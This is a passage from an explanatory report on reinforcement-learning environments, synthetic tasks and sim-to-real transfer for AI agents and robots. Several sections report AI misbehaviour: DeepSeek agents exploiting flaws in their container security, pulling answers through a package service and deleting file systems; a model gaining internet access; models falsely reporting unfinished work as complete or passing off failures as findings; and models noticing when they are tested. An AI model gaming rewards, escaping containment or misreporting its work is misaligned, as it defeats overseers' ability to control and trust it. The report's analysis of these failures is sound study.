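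The economic half of their case is in Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected an attempt at a typical task to grow to about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, with 64 attempts at each task, one training run would cost

500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task

A developer that used the task in five runs would spend $2,400 on computing. Erdil and colleagues think it would make little sense to spend that much on a task that cost $100 to make. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

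The arithmetic is a reason to pay for good tasks, but it doesn't show that people must write them. Suppose a specialist's task costs $2,000, an automatically generated one costs $100, and computing adds $2,400 to each. The totals are then $4,400 and $2,500, so the specialist's task is worth buying only if the model learns at least 76% more from it. That has to be tested, and the result could change as models get better at writing tasks. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the answer.

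Events since 2025 have only partly supported the prediction. Spending on experts grew, but the prices that Barber and Denain heard a few months later were mostly below $2,000. Erdil and colleagues also expected developers to move away from generated tasks, but DeepSeek moved toward them.

### DeepSeek's synthesised environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained partly in 1,827 environments built by an AI agent. Given a type of task, such as planning a trip, the agent collected data from the internet and stored them in a database. It then wrote tools for searching the database and created a simple task, along with one program to solve the task and another to check the solution. The solving program was allowed to use only the tools, so that a model with the same tools could do the task. Once the solution passed the check, the agent made the task harder and repeated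 the process.

One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and each be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. A city with 20 hotels, 50 restaurants and 30 attractions offers about 1.5 million ways to fill a single day, but checking a finished plan takes only a few look-ups.

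This method ensures that the solution and the checker agree, but both could be wrong in the same way. If the agent overlooked that the restaurant limit covers lunch and dinner together, it could make that mistake in both programs, and the task would pass. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removed impossible tasks, but not tasks with a wrong answer that the model could reach.

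The synthesised environments were a small part of the training for agents.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real code | Existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real programming tools | Existing sources |
| General tasks, such as planning trips | 4,417 | Synthesised | Written by models |

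The general tasks made up about 5% of the total, but a version of the model that DeepSeek trained only on them improved substantially on three benchmarks of tool use. A version trained only on search and code didn't improve on those benchmarks. The general tasks were also difficult. An earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% of a sample on the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains after pretraining to better synthesised data and environments, since DeepSeek had left its training algorithms almost unchanged. The company also trained the model to write tasks, rewarding it for ones that were difficult and free of serious flaws.

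To build a coding environment, one agent checks whether a piece of software can run in a container, then designs a task around it. Another installs the software, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts for errors and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek ran millions of containers at once during training.

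Other developers start with working software and break it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba planted bugs in existing programs and generated matching bug reports, and also used real repairs from the software-sharing site GitHub. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes CLI-Gym, a system in which agents deliberately damage a working computer setup to produce examples of errors. A planted bug comes with a known repair, so an agent's attempt to fix it is easy to check. But bugs invented by a model may differ from the ones people introduce by accident.

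Synthetic tasks have also produced strong research agents. *QUEST* (2026) introduces a family of models trained entirely on synthetic tasks to find facts and write reports with sources. The largest, with 35 billion parameters, had the best overall results on eight benchmarks among recent models with public weights.

### When a language model plays the software or the customer

The tools in DeepSeek's trip-planning task are ordinary programs. A developer can have a language model imitate such programs instead of writing them. If an agent calls an accounting tool to create an invoice, the model reads a description of the tool and writes the reply the tool would give. *SynthTools* (2025) used this approach to produce 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, covering 100 fields of work.

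A real accounting program stores an invoice, so it is still there twenty steps later. A language model simulating that program has to keep track of the invoice itself, and could give a different total when the agent looks it up again. Even if each reply is correct 98% of the time, the chance that 30 replies in a row are all correct is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A wrong reply could make the agent fail even though it acted correctly, or let it succeed by doing something the real program would have refused. SynthTools tests how reliably a model can imitate each tool and removes the tools that the model can't imitate.

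Customers are harder to replace with a program. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, a language model plays the customer. DeepSeek had V3.2 play both the employee and the customer, and it scored 63.8 on the airline tasks, 81.1 on the shop tasks and 96.2 on the telephone tasks. These scores measure how well the model serves a copy of itself, which is likely to understand the model's questions and to phrase requests in a way the model can easily interpret.

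When a model trained to be helpful plays the customer, it is likely to be unusually cooperative. If the agent asks for an order number, a postcode and a description of the fault, the model will probably supply all three. A real customer may give the wrong number, answer a different question or hang up. Training only with patient customers gives an agent no incentive to learn to ask for less. Developers can instruct the model to be rude or confused, but they must then know how often real customers are rude or confused and how they behave when they are.

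*EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) presents Surge AI's detailed simulation of a customer-support company, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers and orders. The records make it possible to check whether an agent gave the right refund, but not whether a real customer would have stayed on the line long enough to get it.

### Reward hacking and other failures

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to such hacking over the previous year. For example, an agent might look up a published solution. Software projects keep a record of every change, so an agent asked to fix an old version may find the actual fix later in the record.

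While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek often saw its agents attempt reward hacking. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in the software meant to contain them. Others obtained answers through the service that supplied their containers with software packages. Agents also deleted essential files, in some cases the entire file system. DeepSeek responded by restricting each container's actions and network connections, and by counting an attempt as a failure if the agent crashed its environment.

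Training reinforces reward hacking most strongly on difficult tasks. Suppose a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but the model cheats successfully in one of 16 attempts. The average reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. The training rule compares each attempt's reward with this average, so the cheat counts for +0.94 and each honest failure for −0.06. If half of the attempts had solved the task honestly, the cheat would count for less than +0.5, and each honest solution would count for the same amount.

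A weak verifier can also train a model to misreport its work. Turing's *SDLC Benchmark & RL* tested models on five software engineering tasks. On four of them, Grok 4.20 reported that the task was complete when required parts were missing. A verifier that relied on the model's final message would have passed all four, and training with it would have made such false reports more common. Turing's verifiers checked the work itself and gave the model a reward of only 0.12.

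The usual defence against cheating is to check what an agent did rather than what it reports. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment at Uber AI Solutions that scores agents by the verifiable results of their actions and combines several measures in the reward. Plato also checks how an agent reached its result, including whether it followed the company's rules. Each check makes cheating harder, but someone has to think of it first.

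Another problem is that some environments copy real software poorly. A researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers had a model write a buggy imitation of a website, which was useless for training. Real websites have faults too, and IEEE Spectrum argues that agents will become reliable only if their environments include pop-ups, login walls, broken links and outdated information. But the faults need to resemble those on real websites, because learning to get around a bug found only in the copy doesn't help an agent elsewhere.

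Some environments are also too close to the tests that developers use to measure progress. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, has offered to pay for new ones, including some based on well-known benchmarks. The survey of environment engineering describes many methods for turning existing datasets into interactive tasks. A model trained on an environment built from a benchmark may score well on that benchmark without being better at similar work. DeepSeek avoided this by excluding the environments of its tool-use benchmarks from V3.2's training. Turing invented a company about which nothing had been published. This works only while developers keep the company's tasks out of training, because training on some of the Cirrus Sleep tasks exposes a model to the company's accounts before it attempts the others.

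### Training without live internet

A sealed environment also protects the outside world from the agent. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company wrote that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. It also has its strongest models continually test the containment. Containment can be difficult because, as DeepSeek's experience with the package service shows, even a connection meant only for installing software can let an agent reach something it shouldn't.

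This security makes the environments less realistic. DeepSeek used real search tools for more than half of V3.2's agent tasks. A developer that allows no live connection must instead store copies of web pages, which go out of date, or have a model imitate the web. An agent in such an environment can't discover that a shop has redesigned its checkout page unless somebody has added the new page.

Even when agents train in sealed containers, the developer can bring new information into the next set of environments. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek asked employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their ordinary work and, if they were willing, to send back records. It built imitations of the software in those records and recreated the situations where the model had failed, so that the next version could practise on them. It also turned difficult coding sessions into new tasks.

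Environments that don't use such records depend on the world in other ways. Alibaba plants its bugs in programs that people wrote for their own purposes. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes environments for the semiconductor industry based on real work that experts reviewed. Andrew Ma, a head of research at Turing, describes another of the company's benchmarks as based on real enterprises. Even Cirrus Sleep, whose documents are all fictional, reflects what its authors learned from working with real accounts, including which numbers usually fail to match.

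Simulated workplaces give agents indirect contact with the real world through the experience of human experts. This is cheaper than having an agent practise on a real company, and one expert's experience can support millions of attempts. But it is slower and less complete than acting in the world, because somebody has to notice a problem, record it and build it into an environment. Plato plans to spend part of the money it raised in October 2026 on having agents do real tasks.

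## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to real computer work

An agent that has learned to reconcile the accounts of Cirrus Sleep, a fictional company, is useful only if it can do the same for a real one. Cotra and Narayanan agreed that transfer from cheap simulated tasks to messy real ones would be strong evidence against a speed limit on AI progress. Since their conversation, researchers have tried AI systems on real freelance projects, real software and the everyday work of a research institute.

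### Timothy Lee's argument about office work

Timothy Lee, who had earlier doubted that an AI system could master rocket design in simulation, wrote about office work in Understanding AI in November 2026. He used the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulation and the real world, to explain why AI had transformed programming and mathematics but had changed law, architecture and sales much less. For example, a robot can learn to walk in simulation because the floor doesn't react to it, but hammering a nail depends on forces that are hard to simulate accurately.

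Lee thinks programming and mathematics are easy to simulate accurately. Python follows the same rules in a training container as anywhere else, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof verified by the proof checker Lean. Most other professions are harder to simulate because they involve other people and the wider world. If a developer can't simulate a lawyer's clients, it has to pay people to produce examples, or release an agent that doesn't yet work well and let it learn from its mistakes. Both are slower and more expensive than simulation. Lee therefore doubts that agents will spread through finance, law or mechanical engineering in 2027 the way they spread through software engineering in 2026.

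Programming fits Lee's argument less well than chess does. Python's rules are exact, but a programmer also has to find out what a customer wants and fit new code into a system that other people maintain. Coding agents changed the profession anyway, because programmers kept those tasks and handed over the writing of code. Lawyers could likewise hand over research and drafting. Lee's argument is therefore a better guide to when AI could replace a lawyer than to when it could do most of a lawyer's paperwork.

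### What GDPval includes and leaves out

Lee reports a result that seems to count against his own view. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. People who worked in those occupations wrote the tasks. In one of Lee's examples, a model gets a spreadsheet of a company's recent purchase orders and has to list likely data entry errors. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which they rate the model's work at least as good.

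When OpenAI released GDPval in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. According to Lee, the best models now score more than 85%.

Each task in *GDPval* begins after somebody has worked out what needs doing. The tasks are precisely specified, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. Someone who checks purchase orders might notice that a supplier's invoices look odd, ask the warehouse whether a delivery arrived, and later persuade the supplier to issue a refund. *GDPval* would test only the analysis in between, once all the relevant figures are in a spreadsheet.

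Choosing tasks that represent an occupation is also hard. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. One who directs a camp may spend the day managing activities and equipment, while one at a community centre mostly books rooms and does paperwork. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* concludes that high scores on GDPval and two similar benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Workers would instead delegate more tasks to AI, as programmers already do.

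The rise from 47.6% to 85% also does not by itself measure transfer, because the improvement could come from a general ability that carries over to new work or from practice on simulated office tasks much like the test.

### From a physics simulator to exam questions

Experiments on small models can better distinguish between the two explanations, because the researchers control and publish the extra training. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) trained language models only on simulator-generated questions, then tested them on exam problems written by people.

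In Sim2Reason, the method developed by Prabhudesai and colleagues, a program assembles a random scene, such as several blocks hanging from connected pulleys. The simulator MuJoCo calculates how the blocks move and records their speeds and the forces on them. The program then turns the record into a written question, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. The model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's. The models only read and answer questions, although Carnegie Mellon's own account, *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026), describes them as placed inside virtual worlds. The researchers had previously tried letting models write code for the simulator, but the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong.

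Some questions rewarded models even when they got the physics wrong. For example, if a block rests on a sliding wedge, a model might treat the two as a single object and still get the right number. The researchers checked for this by simulating each scene again with one part removed or with moving parts fixed together, and they discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This removed only about 15% of the questions, but when they were left in, the smallest model improved only about a fifth as much.

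The main test used 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Model | Before training | After training in Sim2Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

A gain of 5.4 points on 77 problems is only about four more correct answers, but all five models improved. The 32-billion-parameter model gained much more on mechanics questions from India's engineering entrance exam, which were closer to the simulator's scenes. Its score rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. It also failed all eight attempts at a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star before training, but succeeded in four of eight afterwards, even though the simulator could not represent that problem.

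When the researchers instead trained the smallest model on 17,000 ordinary mathematics problems, it scored 10.0% on the Olympiad problems, a gain more than half as large as Sim2Reason's, so part of what carried over wasn't specific to physics. The 30-billion-parameter model also wrote longer answers as training went on, and its accuracy rose with their length. Simulated practice may have taught the models to work through calculations more thoroughly, which would help in many subjects.

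Training with the simulator worked about as well as training on human-written problems. Another model built on the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 was trained on more than 5,000 physics problems from competitions and textbooks. It scored 38.6%, roughly one problem fewer than the Sim2Reason version. But an Olympiad problem gives the relevant masses and has a definite answer. Sim2Reason provides no practice at finding out what is relevant, which a physicist with a faulty instrument has to do.

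Other experiments have found transfer between quite different subjects. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues had a small language model play simple games against itself, and it became better at mathematics. Absolute Zero, a model trained on coding exercises it wrote itself, also improved at mathematics. Transfer isn't automatic, though. When DeepSeek trained a model only on search and code, the training didn't carry over to its tool-use benchmarks.

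### Finding bugs in real software

Computer security provides evidence from much stronger models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a version of Anthropic's best public model with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that it found 89.6% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for the previous version. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that the new version also roughly doubled the old one's results when searching for bugs in the Firefox browser (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Earlier models had already found many of Firefox's easier bugs, so the new version's search was harder. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and companies choose favourable comments for a product launch, but Firefox is real software that hundreds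 of millions of people use.

AI agents have also left test environments and compromised real systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026.

Lee would expect this kind of transfer, because Firefox in a container is the same program that people use. Cases where the simulation has to include people are harder.

### A simulated shop and a real one

In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders stock by email from suppliers played by a language model, and a formula determines how much customers buy at each price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, while a person who tried the simulation once finished with $844. But Claude was not dependable in every run. In one, it decided that the business had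 closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report the charge to the FBI.

The same year, in an experiment called Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. It lost money over about a month. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid.

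The simulated customers in Vending-Bench responded to prices, but none asked for a discount or ordered a block of tungsten as a joke, so the simulation gave an agent no practice at refusing such requests. The comparison is still rough, because it involves a single shop and two different models, and Anthropic's employees enjoyed testing the shopkeeper's limits more than most customers would.

Part of the gap proved easy to close. In the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better records of customers and stock, and had to check costs before they quoted a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But people could still talk the models into bad decisions, and journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away much of its stock. Andon Labs had meanwhile drawn on its experience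 with real shops to build a harder simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which some suppliers overcharge or fail to deliver.

Models have improved a lot since then. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments put them out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, but it could not learn from reading alone whether salespeople would pay for the newsletter.

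Success in business also depends on what competitors do. Narayanan told Cotra he wasn't sure what it would mean for an AI system to be able to run a company successfully, since every rival could use a copy of the same system. A simulated market can include such rivals, but its designers would have to predict how the rivals would behave.

### Code that passes its tests

Software maintainers want new code to do more than pass tests. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR's staff read the code, they found that the projects could not have accepted any of it as it was. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, and even the versions that worked needed on average nearly half an hour more work.

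METR later asked active maintainers to review several newer agents' solutions that had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these solutions, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some good human code.

Lee is right that a program behaves the same way inside and outside a container. The gap here comes from the verifier. A developer could narrow it by adding tests for documentation and style, or by having another model review the code, but some of what maintainers want depends on their plans for the project.

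Benchmark scores suggest a similar gap in stronger models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which come from public software projects, but only 29.3% in FrontierCode, which applies the standards of commercial software. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole difference. On a newer version of FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

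### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that clients have already bought. The Scale Labs page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and sound editing. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

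When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best score was 2.5%. Almost half of the failed projects were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early. The later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

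| Date | Best system | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is some of the strongest evidence against a lasting gap. These were real commissions with awkward files and demanding standards, and within about a year the best system went from failing nearly all of them to completing two in five. But other leading models were well behind in November. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

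The index excludes any project that requires talking with the client, so it hardly tests Lee's claim about people. It also excludes work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with a model that opened the files and judged the work. The researchers adjusted this automated reviewer until it passed about 3% of the older models' work, as the human reviewers had, and then used it to evaluate two new models.

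| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. Someone who opened the design file would notice the problem, but a judge that can't use the design software well may look only at the picture. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress. But if it had been used as a verifier to train AI models, it would have rewarded a lot of work that clients would reject.

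### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI's newsletter *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that complex benchmarks such as GDPval were a poor way to predict when AI could do a job. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

Epoch then built a larger collection of its regular tasks, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research. Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

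In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement.

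*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a further round with six models. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's tasks change as AI improves. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Cotra had described the same difficulty with a proposal to track the share of open software issues that AI solves. Once people use AI for the issues it can handle, the ones left open are those it can't. A test made up of work that people still do will therefore tend to show a gap as long as people have any work left.

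### What else could explain the gap

A model may have the skill for a job but lack the information or tools. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval scores rose when models had more context, put more effort into reasoning or had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The Remote Labor Index gave agents more resources between its launch and July 2026. The budget for each project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents could use more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. Some of the rise in scores from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from these changes. They explain less of the later rise from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, since both models came after them.

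It is easy to give an agent tools but often hard to give it context. An employee who has to write down everything the agent needs to know about a client is still doing a large part of the job. To find this out itself, the agent would have to ask people questions and notice when their answers were inconsistent, a skill that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't test.

The gap may also shrink as models become more capable in general. Anthropic's figures for its last two Fable models show improvement on very different kinds of work.

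| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| Demanding programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% |

A small improvement in a basic skill can make a large difference to a long project. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the project 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. But this effect can't fully explain agents' results on the freelance projects, because in July the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They also still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music.

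General ability also doesn't guarantee that a model will do what people want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what a user has asked for. Mowshowitz thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's opinion, but it is what one would expect from training with a judge like the one that overrated the freelance projects.

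Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5.2 improved through broad transfer or through practice on similar simulated projects. Either would be a success for simulation, but broad transfer would cost developers much less, because skills learned in a limited set of environments would spread and they wouldn't have to build new ones for every profession. The improvement could also have come partly from records of real use, which would make it evidence that contact with the real world helps.

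A developer that knows exactly what its model trained on may still misjudge how the model will behave at work. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in real use.

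## Robots and self-driving cars

Researchers can measure the sim-to-real gap more directly for a robot than for an office agent, because they can run the same trained network in a simulator and on a physical robot. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate objects such as a cone or a cube on a table, using only computer-drawn pictures. The networks' error was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on the simulated pictures they had trained on and about 1.5 centimetres on photographs of a real table. The difference was small enough for a robot arm to use the networks to pick objects out of clutter.

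Simulators leave out a lot of physics. Tobin and colleagues give the examples of bending parts, slack between gears, wear and tear, and moving fluids. An engineer can measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match, but this is slow and some differences always remain. The alternative is to train in so many slightly different simulators that the real world resembles one of them.

### Domain randomization

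Tobin and colleagues chose the second approach, called domain randomization. For every picture, they changed the camera position, the lights, the clutter on the table and the colours of everything in view. Many of the patterns looked nothing like a real table. They wrote that, with enough variety, the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation".

For a robot that moves, developers also vary physical properties such as friction and mass. Let φ stand for one choice of all these settings, and R(π, φ) for the reward that a network π earns in a simulator with those settings. Ordinary training looks for the network with the highest reward at a single φ. Domain randomization looks for the network with the highest

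average of R(π, φ) over all φ in the range Φ

Suppose the friction between a robot's fingers and a box is 0.62, but engineers know only that it is between 0.4 and 0.9. If they vary the simulated friction across that range, the network trains on values both above and below the true one. A wider range is more likely to include the true value, but it also makes the task harder to learn. The network may learn a cautious grip that works across the range but isn't ideal for any particular level of friction.

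The idea of randomising simulators goes back at least to 1997. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) credits Jakobi, who proposed completely randomising the parts of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest.

OpenAI used the method to teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used software that widened the range of simulated conditions as training went on, much as POET's obstacle courses got harder for its walkers. They also gave the network a memory, which let it adjust its movements during an attempt based on how the cube was responding. This reduces the drawback of training over a wide range of conditions. According to Construction Physics, a newsletter about engineering, the total practice was equivalent to 13,000 years.

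The network had to learn only how to move the fingers, because existing software worked out which faces of the cube to turn. Some experiments used a cube with built-in sensors, and the hand often failed on thoroughly scrambled cubes.

The network trained only in simulation, but the simulator depended on real measurements. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one and found that the joints moved differently. On the real hand, as on a human one, the lower part of a finger bends before the tip. They added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers, and the trained network did significantly better. Randomizing the friction could not have fixed the mismatch, because randomization only changes settings that the simulator already has.

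Walking is the clearest success for simulation. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, published by the robotics company Figure in March 2025, describes how the company's humanoid robot learned to walk. Thousands of simulated robots, each with slightly different physical properties, practised on varied ground with simulated trips, slips and shoves. The simulator produced years of experience in a few hours. Figure then installed the trained neural network on ten real robots, which walked without further training. A control loop on each robot measured and corrected the force in its joints about a thousand times a second, which made up for errors in the simulated motors.

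Understanding AI reports that nearly every company building humanoids now teaches them to walk this way. The start-up Skild trained a network for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and it could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

### Hammers, shirts and water

Hands are harder to train in simulation than legs. A walking robot mostly touches the ground, which is hard and doesn't move, and the robot can correct a bad step with the next one. A robot with a hammer has to control an object that can shift in its grip. If a 30-centimetre hammer turns by one degree at each blow, its head moves by about half a centimetre, so after two or three blows the robot misses the nail. A simulator that gets friction slightly wrong may leave out this turning, and a robot trained in it would not learn to correct its grip.

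In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. When they rewarded it only for driving in the nail, it failed, because random movements almost never do that. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly, which probably wouldn't have worked on a real robot. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used a better technique.

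The robot had two separate problems. A perfect simulator would have corrected the grip, but the robot would still have had to find its first success. Demonstrations solve this coverage problem even if the simulator is inaccurate, which is one reason developers value them so highly.

Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a shirt simulated as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers for the positions alone. Each point pulls on its neighbours, and layers of cloth slide over one another or stick. A small error in one fold can change which part of the shirt the robot sees next. In water, the neighbours of each bit keep changing.

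### Mixing simulated and real practice

Developers can train a robot on a mix of simulated and real demonstrations, a method called co-training. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, including moving objects around a kitchen, shutting a cupboard and pouring a ball from a cup. They had only 20 or 50 real demonstrations of each task.

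Some of the simulated data came from existing kitchen simulations not designed for these tasks. The rest came from simulations that matched each task's goal, robot, furniture and kinds of objects, but didn't copy the real room exactly.

| Training data | Average success on real robots |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 45.3% |
| Real and general simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and matched simulations | 81.1% |
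| All three | 83.2% |

Shutting the cupboard had an unusually large effect on these averages because its success rate rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, adding both kinds of simulation raises average success by 27 percentage points instead of 38. The general simulations still produced most of the improvement that the matched ones did, and they required no extra design work.

The small amount of real data was important too. The humanoid learned to move a cup best when 99% of its training examples came from simulation. When Maddukuri and colleagues raised the share to 99.5% and beyond, its success rate fell from 95% to 60%. People also recorded the first simulated demonstrations by operating the virtual robots a few dozen times. Software then adapted and recombined these recordings into thousands more.

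*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied a single task in more depth: a robot had to push a T-shaped block to a marked position. With 10 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised it from 10 to 19. With 150 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded every time without simulation.

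To run many more trials, Wei and colleagues had a second simulator, with different physics, stand in for the real world. The error in the robot's movements was roughly proportional to

S^(−0.285) × T^(−0.587)

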